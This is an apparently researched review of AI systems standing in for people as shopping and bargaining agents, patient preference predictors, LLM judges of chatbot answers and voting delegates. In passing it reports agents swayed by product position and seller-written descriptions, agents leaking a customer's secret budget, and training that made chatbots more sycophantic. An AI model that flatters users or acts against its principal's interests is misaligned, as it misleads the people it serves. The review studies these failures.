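The researchers assigned the chips' values, so the game measures gains from trade and does not measure whether an agent can work out what someone wants. An agent may even score well by failing to represent someone. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which studied the same game, reports that people often swap chips one for one and seem to follow unwritten rules of fairness. If a player cares about a fair swap, a delegate that ignores fairness earns more chips but acts against that player's wishes. The low demand for the delegate does not show that people knowingly gave up money for control, because nobody had told them how well the AI played.

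### What sways a shopping agent

In an online shop the price is usually fixed, so the agent only has to choose a product. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on 17 models by having them put one product from each of 50 similar pairs in the cart. Some trials added a "nudge" to one product's page, such as a line calling it a best seller. Thirty people also chose between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. The medians are calculated from the individual models' results.

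| Feature of the product | 30 people | Median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4 | 2 | −35 to 89 |
| Higher customer rating | 5 | 49 | 3 to 81 |
| Lower price | 9 | 24 | −1 to 34 |
| Nudge | 10 | 9 | −4 to 37 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten times as easy to sway as people, or more. That is true of most models' responses to ratings, but the median model responded to nudges and product order about as much as people did. The largest figures for nudges and order come from particular models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always chose the first product it was shown. Nudges had a much larger effect when both products had the same rating and price, adding 38 points for the median model, but no people took that version of the test. Some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", are also good reasons to buy a product.

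The human figures are averages over 30 people, so they may understate how strongly each person responds to things like price. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though price decided every person's choice. In that case, a model that made the same choice for everybody would suit only half of them.

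Telling the agent about the customer helps, but the agent tends to overreact to what it is told. When Cherep and colleagues added that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice and ratings lost most of their influence, even though most people on a tight budget would still pay a few cents more for something much better.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, varied where products appeared on a page of eight. They gave each product a score that depends on its price, rating, position and so on, and modelled its chance of selection as

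e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds 1.22 to its score, while multiplying its price by k subtracts 1.62 × ln k. These effects cancel out when k = e^(1.22/1.62), or about 2.1, so a product could cost about twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and still sell as well. The figure is similar for GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row offsets a price increase of only 17%. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, to 24% with Claude and to 43% with Gemini.

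Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Sellers can also exploit such habits. When another AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. However, three quarters of the individual rewrites made no significant difference.

Neither experiment can show whether agents buy what their users want, because the agents had no real users. Allouah and colleagues told theirs to choose for "a typical person" and did not compare their choices with people's. Position effects are still a bad sign, since hardly anyone prefers a toothpaste because of the column it appears in. Allouah and colleagues also ran a few tests with a clear right answer. When a customer specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models made almost no mistakes. But when eight listings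 were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer releases made fewer outright mistakes in Allouah and colleagues' tests, but their biases did not steadily decrease. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top row, so an update could change what an agent buys for a customer who still wants the same things.

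### When a good description raises the price

Getting the right item and getting a good price can also conflict. An agent needs to know about its principal to choose well, but its behaviour may then reveal to the seller how much the principal would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026) simulated this in *When Agents Shop for You*, using agents shopping for headphones. Some agents received a description of a customer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable noise cancellation. Each description suggested a particular maximum price, from $50 to $500, without mentioning a budget. Other agents received the maximum itself, with strict orders to keep it secret.

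Another LLM then read the agents' conversations with the seller and estimated what each customer would pay. With the descriptions, its estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar the customer was willing to pay, but with the secret budgets they rose by only 21 cents. Deleting every reference to the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations hardly helped, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed what the customer would pay.

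The customers in this experiment were invented, and no seller used the estimates to charge them more. Real people's descriptions of themselves may reveal less about what they would pay than these descriptions, which were written to suggest a price. But a secret budget gives the agent almost no information about which headphones to buy, so a customer who wants it to choose well can't avoid the problem just by withholding the description.

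## Treatment choices: relatives and AI as stand-ins for patients

When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia and left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient named in advance or the next of kin. In most US states, the surrogate's job is to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called "substituted judgment". Researchers have tested for decades how often surrogates correctly predict a patient's choice, and their results offer a human benchmark for AI.

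### How well surrogates predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients read hypothetical situations and said which treatments they would want, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped after a stroke had left them in a coma, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. Across 151 scenarios, surrogates were right 68% of the time.

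Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), reports a similar median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. It includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had heard the patient's views predicted better, so the finding about conversations is less certain than the 68% accuracy figure. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), conversations mainly seem to make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know".

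Whether 68% is good depends on how someone who had never met the patient would score. The stroke study *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 patients and their surrogates about four choices, each involving a clot-dissolving drug. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the score of a stand-in that gives every patient the most common answer.

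| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates lost all four times. The constant stand-in has a small advantage because its answers come from the same 200 patients, and in the last row a survey of other people might have pointed to the wrong answer. But the surrogates also did badly on a measure that allows for popular answers:

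kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug. A patient and a randomly chosen surrogate would therefore agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Actual agreement was 96%, which gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the last row kappa was −0.02, so surrogates matched their own patients no better than they would have matched strangers.

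Some of these errors may come from surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that differences in how much risk people accept may explain some of the errors.

### Guessing from similar patients

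If knowing the patient adds so little, a rule based on other people's wishes might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested one in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both scores are well above 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier.

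The rule and the surrogates make different mistakes, though. In a national survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong only about the others, whereas a surrogate might know that a particular patient is an exception.

More data on what different people want could reduce this problem. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the "patient preference predictor" in 2014. A large survey would ask people what they would want in various medical situations and record facts such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the patient probably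 would too.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) published the first working version based on machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used facts a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

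The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6% figure because the models and partners were tested on the same question and the same sample. Demographic facts alone predicted a person's answer better than their partner did. But if, say, 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, the best model would be less than six percentage points more accurate than always guessing yes. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no such system had entered clinical practice 18 years after the original proposal.

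### A model trained on one patient

A predictor based on similar people will tend to fail patients who are unlike others of their age and background. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed training an LLM further on material about one patient. They call it the P4. Its training data could include:

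- emails, blog posts and social media posts;
- past treatment decisions in the patient's medical records;
- answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, or choices in experiments that force trade-offs;
- relatives' answers about the patient, collected after the patient loses capacity.

Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept. The P4 would also estimate how sure she was of her preference and how much she wanted her family involved. Earp and colleagues want it to inform the family's decision, with the patient's prior consent where possible.

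Medical records may be a poor guide to what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the care orders on file matched patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would partly learn what the hospital had decided.

### Tests of LLMs on treatment choices

Few researchers have tested LLMs on treatment choices, and the clearest results come from simulated patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used real choices by people who had had cancer to generate 50 artificial patients, each with answers to 48 questions. The treatment options differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate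 test, its accuracy was 53% after seeing five answers, hardly better than tossing a coin, and 64% after ten.

The same group then simulated 605 patients choosing between donor kidneys in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). The kidneys differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. One choice reveals little about a patient, so the 75.5% probably reflects, in large part, what most people want from a kidney. The 4.5-point gain from seeing four more choices is better evidence that GPT-4 learned something about individuals.

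Simulated patients may be easier to predict than real ones. The simulated kidney patients followed a statistical model in which each patient gives a fixed weight to each feature, with some randomness added. Real patients may change their minds halfway through or refuse to trade survival against money. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used real people's decisions on a related question, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing LLMs 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the decisions contained useful information that the LLMs didn't use. Choosing between patients is a moral judgement about other people, and may reveal little about what someone wants for themselves.

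The P4 itself has not yet been formally tested. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they are still working on a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version, which learns from their answers to structured scenarios. The page gives no sample size and no score for relatives on the same questions.

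Earp and colleagues point to the stand-ins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews, and write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a normalised accuracy, meaning the match rate divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is a plain match rate. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.85 is a match rate of 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, the same as the surrogates'. Park and colleagues also asked different questions, mostly about social attitudes and personality.

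### Is a correct prediction enough?

Some philosophers would object even to a predictor that was always right. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, discusses the worry that using such systems disrespects patients' autonomy. Earp and colleagues attribute to John the strong version of this view, in which a decision for a patient should rest only on reasons and evidence that the patient used or would have used. On this view, if a woman would refuse a treatment on religious grounds, the decision should not rest on the fact that most women her age refuse it.

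Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would use the patient's own words and choices. They add that nobody requires relatives to know the patient's reasons. If a daughter remembers her father saying he would never want a breathing machine, doctors will take that seriously even if she never learned why. This is a good reply to the demand for reasons, but the daughter is passing on a decision her father made, while a predictor may be inferring an answer to a question he never considered.

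Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, bases a dilemma on this difference. If the patient's emails contain a relevant statement, the family should read it themselves, with its date and context, because a trained model doesn't preserve whether the patient was joking. If the emails contain nothing relevant, the model's prediction relies on patterns in the general population, though it may be written in the patient's style. Marchegiani would have AI search the patient's files and show the family the original passages.

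The dilemma leaves out evidence that is informative only when combined. A patient's past treatment decisions might form a pattern, as the lottery choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment did, and a search for quotations could miss it. But those lotteries closely resembled each other, while someone's emails may have very little to do with tube feeding. A personalised model could also still mislead a family, and *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) argues that calling it a person's "twin" encourages misplaced trust.

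Another objection to AI predictions is that autonomy means learning the facts, weighing them and deciding for oneself. This is no reason to prefer relatives to a model, because a relative can't give an unconscious patient that kind of autonomy either, as *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024) points out. If autonomy instead means receiving care that fits one's own preferences, the more accurate stand-in serves it better.

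Patients may also care about who decides. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. By contrast, a common view among the 26 experienced surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made, though 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than trying to guess the patient's choice.

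### When wishes change

All these studies compare predictions with what people say while they are well enough to answer, but people may want something else by the time an emergency comes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but roughly 30% changed unpredictably.

Suppose 30% of patients reverse their answer to the relevant question after a survey. A stand-in that predicted every survey answer correctly would be right for 70% of patients. One that predicted 68% of the survey answers correctly would be right for about 57%, if the reversals were unrelated to its errors (0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3). Relatives may notice a change of mind that is never recorded in the patient's files, but Earp and colleagues point out that a model could have data from recent weeks in which the relatives had not been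 in touch.

It is also unclear which choice a stand-in should predict. Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should follow a patient's deeper values, even when fear would have led the patient to choose differently. Someone with a phobia of needles might refuse a drip they would otherwise want. If the P4 recommended the drip, it would be working as its designers intend, but a test against the patient's stated choices would count the recommendation as an error.

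Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions on people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing the predictions with what these people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. Muhammad Ahmad, a researcher at the University of Washington, plans a test with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. The eventual aim is for predictions to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are. Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. These patients may be more likely to say that they wanted treatment than those who died or couldn't answer would have been.

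## AI raters in place of human raters of AI answers

Predictions about chatbot answers are easier to check than predictions about treatment, because developers can show people two answers and ask which is better. But they need so many of these judgements that they often ask another AI system instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe a procedure for this:

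1. Two models answer the same question.
2. An LLM acting as the judge reads the question and both answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie.
3. The judge does this again with the answers in the opposite order. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Otherwise the result is a tie.
4. Researchers add up the results over many questions to get each model's win rate.

Developers can also use the judge's choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts how much people will like it. A common formula turns the scores into predictions:

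probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. A chatbot in training learns to write answers that score highly, so it can also learn the judge's mistakes. (Some systems use a reward model to rank draft group statements in the same way.)

### How often judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions. They defined agreement as the chance that two raters, one from each group being compared, choose the same answer to a randomly selected question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

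A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by always picking the popular answer, which is also why normalised accuracy can exceed 1. But people's disagreement still limits how well any judge can do. If two people agree 81% of the time, a judge can agree with them at most 89% of the time when the disagreement is spread evenly over the questions, and at most 81% when it is concentrated in questions that split people 50–50. GPT-4's 85% was therefore close to the limit, though the comparison is rough because the human and GPT-4 figures come from different sets of votes. Agreement also depended on which models wrote the answers, rising from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

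These results date from 2023. Newer LLM judges come closer to the rate at which people agree with each other on some tasks than on others. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM and six people labelled whether chatbot answers broke particular rules. The LLM agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. LLM judges did worse when rating suggestions for improving a product's design in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026). Their agreement with the human majority, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.72 between experts. GPT-5.4 was too generous at first, and reached 0.48 only after the researchers told it to judge more conservatively.

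Adding more AI judges has limited benefit because they tend to share opinions. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight LLMs judge chatbot answers that contained advertising. The judges agreed with one another about 70% of the time, but their majority vote predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. A judge's consistency doesn't help much either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with people's.

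### Order, length and style

When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) found that order still affects the verdicts of a recent judge, gpt-6-luna. Appearing first gave an answer an advantage of 0.24 to 0.48 on the scale of the formula above, which raises an even chance of winning to about 56–62%. Averaging over both orders removes this constant advantage, but not the inconsistency in individual verdicts. The judge favoured the same answer under all four combinations of order and labels in only about 55% of comparisons.

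Judges may also favour long answers. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Among newer judges, gpt-6-luna slightly prefers shorter answers, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges.

But people like long answers too, so a judge that ignored length could represent them less well. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people rank their conversations with four chatbots and had GPT-4o rank the same conversations in their place. Longer replies improved a chatbot's ranking about equally with people and with GPT-4o, but the order of the conversations affected the two differently. People ranked the first conversation best 24% of the time and the last 29% of the time, while GPT-4o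 ranked the first best 34% of the time and the last 15%.

Evidence that judges prefer their own writing is less clear. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but there was too little data to establish a bias. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not just to which model wrote it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that judges strongly favoured creative writing by reasoning models, even though most of the judges were older than such models. The paper suggests the judges may be responding to surface features such as sentence length.

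### A judge that always sides with the majority

Suppose 100 users each compare the same ten pairs of answers, and every pair contains a short answer and a detailed one. Sixty users always prefer the short answer, and forty always prefer the detailed one. The judge always picks the short one.

The judge agrees with the majority on all ten pairs. It agrees with a random user 60% of the time, while two random users agree with each other only about 52% of the time. By Zheng and colleagues' measure, the judge therefore does better than a person, even though it is wrong on all ten pairs for forty users.

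Now suppose forty users still prefer the detailed answer in each pair, but a different forty each time, so that everyone is in the minority on four pairs out of ten.

| | Same 40 users every time | Different 40 users each time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with a random user | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two random users | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement with the worst-served user | 0% | 60% |

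Anonymous votes look identical whether the same forty users are always in the minority or the minority keeps changing. In the first case, a developer could satisfy everyone by giving those forty a chatbot that writes detailed answers, but in the second, no user has a general preference for detail to cater to. Researchers need to know which votes came from the same person to tell the two cases apart.

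With few raters, the majority answer can depend on luck. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* notes that when people agree about as often as chance would predict, the majority answer depends on who happened to take part.

### Records of who preferred what

The PRISM dataset, collected in 2023, records each person's ratings separately. It contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with facts about each person and their own description of how an AI should behave. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. The median person made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same answers, so researchers can also see how opinions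 differ on a single question.

A dataset can only record preferences among the answers people see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but their votes cannot show this difference if every reply is secular. Averaged across 21 models, only 15% of sets of four answers to everyday prompts included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this method.

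Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and concluded that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person saw 20 prompts, with about seven on each main value dimension, so some people would look unusually traditional or secular by chance.

Small samples are an even bigger problem in *Personalized Benchmarking* by Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026). They ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with one standard formula and 0.04 with another. This large difference, from the same votes, suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise. The average user had asked about 59 questions, which is not many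 for ranking 20 models.

### Judges that know the user

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI judges predict individual users' choices. The table shows results for PRISM users with Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4% |
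| Demographic facts | 53.9% |
| Notes on the user from earlier conversations | 54.2% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 57.8% |
| A reward model trained on many users' choices | 63.5% |

The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. As with the lotteries, past choices helped more than a description of the person. But the reward model did better still with no information about the individual user, because it was trained on thousands of other people's choices, while the judge had only a few of the user's own.

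Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each talked with four chatbots, usually on four different subjects, and ranked the chatbots each time. GPT-4o then received the person's profile and the transcripts, and predicted the ranking. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

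GPT-4o's rankings closely matched people's on the chatbots' overall popularity, with a correlation of 0.99, but there were only four chatbots and GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong order. When it had to hold the conversations itself, its accuracy for individuals fell to 32.3%. The most popular chatbot was people's favourite in 31.8% of opening rounds, so a judge that always named it would have done about as well in those rounds.

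Two of the four chatbots had received extra training on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an adjustment for each user. People chose the personalised one first in 31.8% of opening rounds, the pooled one in 28.5% and the original model in 22.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. The extra training also made the chatbots more sycophantic, and people rated sycophantic replies higher, so an AI rater that predicted those ratings perfectly would also rate sycophantic replies higher.

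An AI rater can predict a person's judgments better from their past choices and explanations than from the choices alone. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained raters to choose between answers, or say they had no preference, and then talk through their reasons. With eight of a rater's past choices and explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in predicting that rater's judgments rose from 48% to 58% for which answer was less harmful, and from 50% to 56% for which was more helpful. This was the best of many set-ups, and the average gains across all of them were 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

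The examples carried personal information, since the judge did better with a rater's own examples than with someone else's. But when a rater disagreed with the majority, the judge was right only 36–37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three options. Overall, the judge was not significantly more accurate than always predicting the rater's most common answer. He et al. did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again, so the highest score a judge could have reached is unknown.

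Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual tastes by splitting a reward model's score into two parts:

score for a user = score shared by everyone + that user's own adjustment.

On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The adjustments made no reliable difference on PRISM either.

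To check that the method could detect individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong, consistent differences of that kind, but it might have missed weaker ones or ones that depend on the subject. This fits the right-hand column of the example better than the left, with people disagreeing often but no fixed minority that the model can identify.

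Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting bug in the published software for an earlier personalisation method. It put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so a model could spot the preferred answer without learning anything about the user. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

AI judges do better when they are told what the user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with a written list of each user's criteria favoured the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were clear-cut (people rated the two answers 0.97 and 0.12 out of 1 on average), but the result suggests that finding out the criteria is harder than applying them. Without the criteria, a judge can score a friendly tone as personalisation. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the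 user. An AI judge's personalisation score for its answers rose by 369%.

### Asking the public how models should behave

Companies also have to decide how a model should behave by default. OpenAI sets this out in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

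Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the right answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read.

On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the model mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

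The 80% figure could mean that everyone disagrees occasionally or that a minority disagrees nearly every time, as in the example of the short and detailed answers, so it does not establish that the Model Spec suits 80% of people. OpenAI does not report how often participants agreed with each other, which would give a human ceiling to compare the figure with. The ranking also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets vague rules, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have made it favour popular answers.

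OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, a researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes. In another, an AI model proposed them and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed, but the AI missed, that in one conversation participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

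OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

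## How individual errors add up in a group total

OpenAI's 80% agreement figure doesn't show whose preferences the model got wrong. When AI delegates vote on people's behalf, the result can depend on whose preferences they get wrong.

### Two votes with the same accuracy

Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 people (55%) support a proposal, and each person's delegate votes yes or no for them. The table compares two sets of delegates, each of which votes correctly for 79% of people.

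| | Equal errors | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters whose delegate votes no | 21% | 30% |
| Opponents whose delegate votes yes | 21% | 10% |
| Yes votes for supporters | 4,345 | 3,850 |
| Yes votes for opponents | 945 | 450 |
| Total yes votes | 5,290 (52.9%) | 4,300 (43%) |

With equal errors the proposal still passes, but with unequal errors it loses heavily. In general,

reported support = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b,

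where p is true support, a is the share of supporters whose delegates get them wrong, and b is the same share for opponents. If a and b both equal e, the majority's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Here that turns 5 points into 2.9. As long as e is below 50%, equal errors make a majority look smaller but don't reverse it on average.

The total is exactly right when the two kinds of mistake are equally numerous, which can happen even with very poor delegates. If someone shuffled the 10,000 true ballots and handed them back at random, the count would still be 55%, though only about half the voters would hold a ballot that matched their own view. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about simulated survey answers in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Delegates that are right about 94% of people can still get the result wrong, because reported support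 falls to 49% if all their mistakes concern supporters. A match rate therefore guarantees the result of a 55–45 vote only if it is above 95%. Otherwise, researchers need to know a and b separately.

### Why more delegates may not help

Chance can also reverse a majority. If delegates have equal error rates and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will oppose a proposal that 55 people in a group of 100 support about 20% of the time. With the same share of support, this happens about 1% of the time for 1,000 people and practically never for 10,000. But delegates that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are often not independent.

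Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let a delegate's error be its vote minus its principal's true preference. Suppose each error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r. The sum of n errors then has a variance made up of n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average error = v/n + (1 − 1/n) × r × v.

As n grows, the first part disappears and the second approaches rv. The delegates are therefore only as reliable as

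n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. Even with a correlation of just 0.01, a million delegates count as at most 100, and 100 independent delegates got the majority wrong about one time in five.

A shared bias is an error in the same direction for everyone, and it doesn't shrink as the group grows. In the weekend-planning example from Chen and colleagues, Alice's and Bob's stand-ins drift halfway towards the model's prior of 50%, which lowers the pair's average from 55% to 52.5%. If a million people had the same average taste and the same kind of stand-in, their average would still be 2.5 points too low.

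The available measurements of r come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges like them could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

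Using better models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to be wrong together. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models counted as 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, so greater independence did not make up for lower accuracy.

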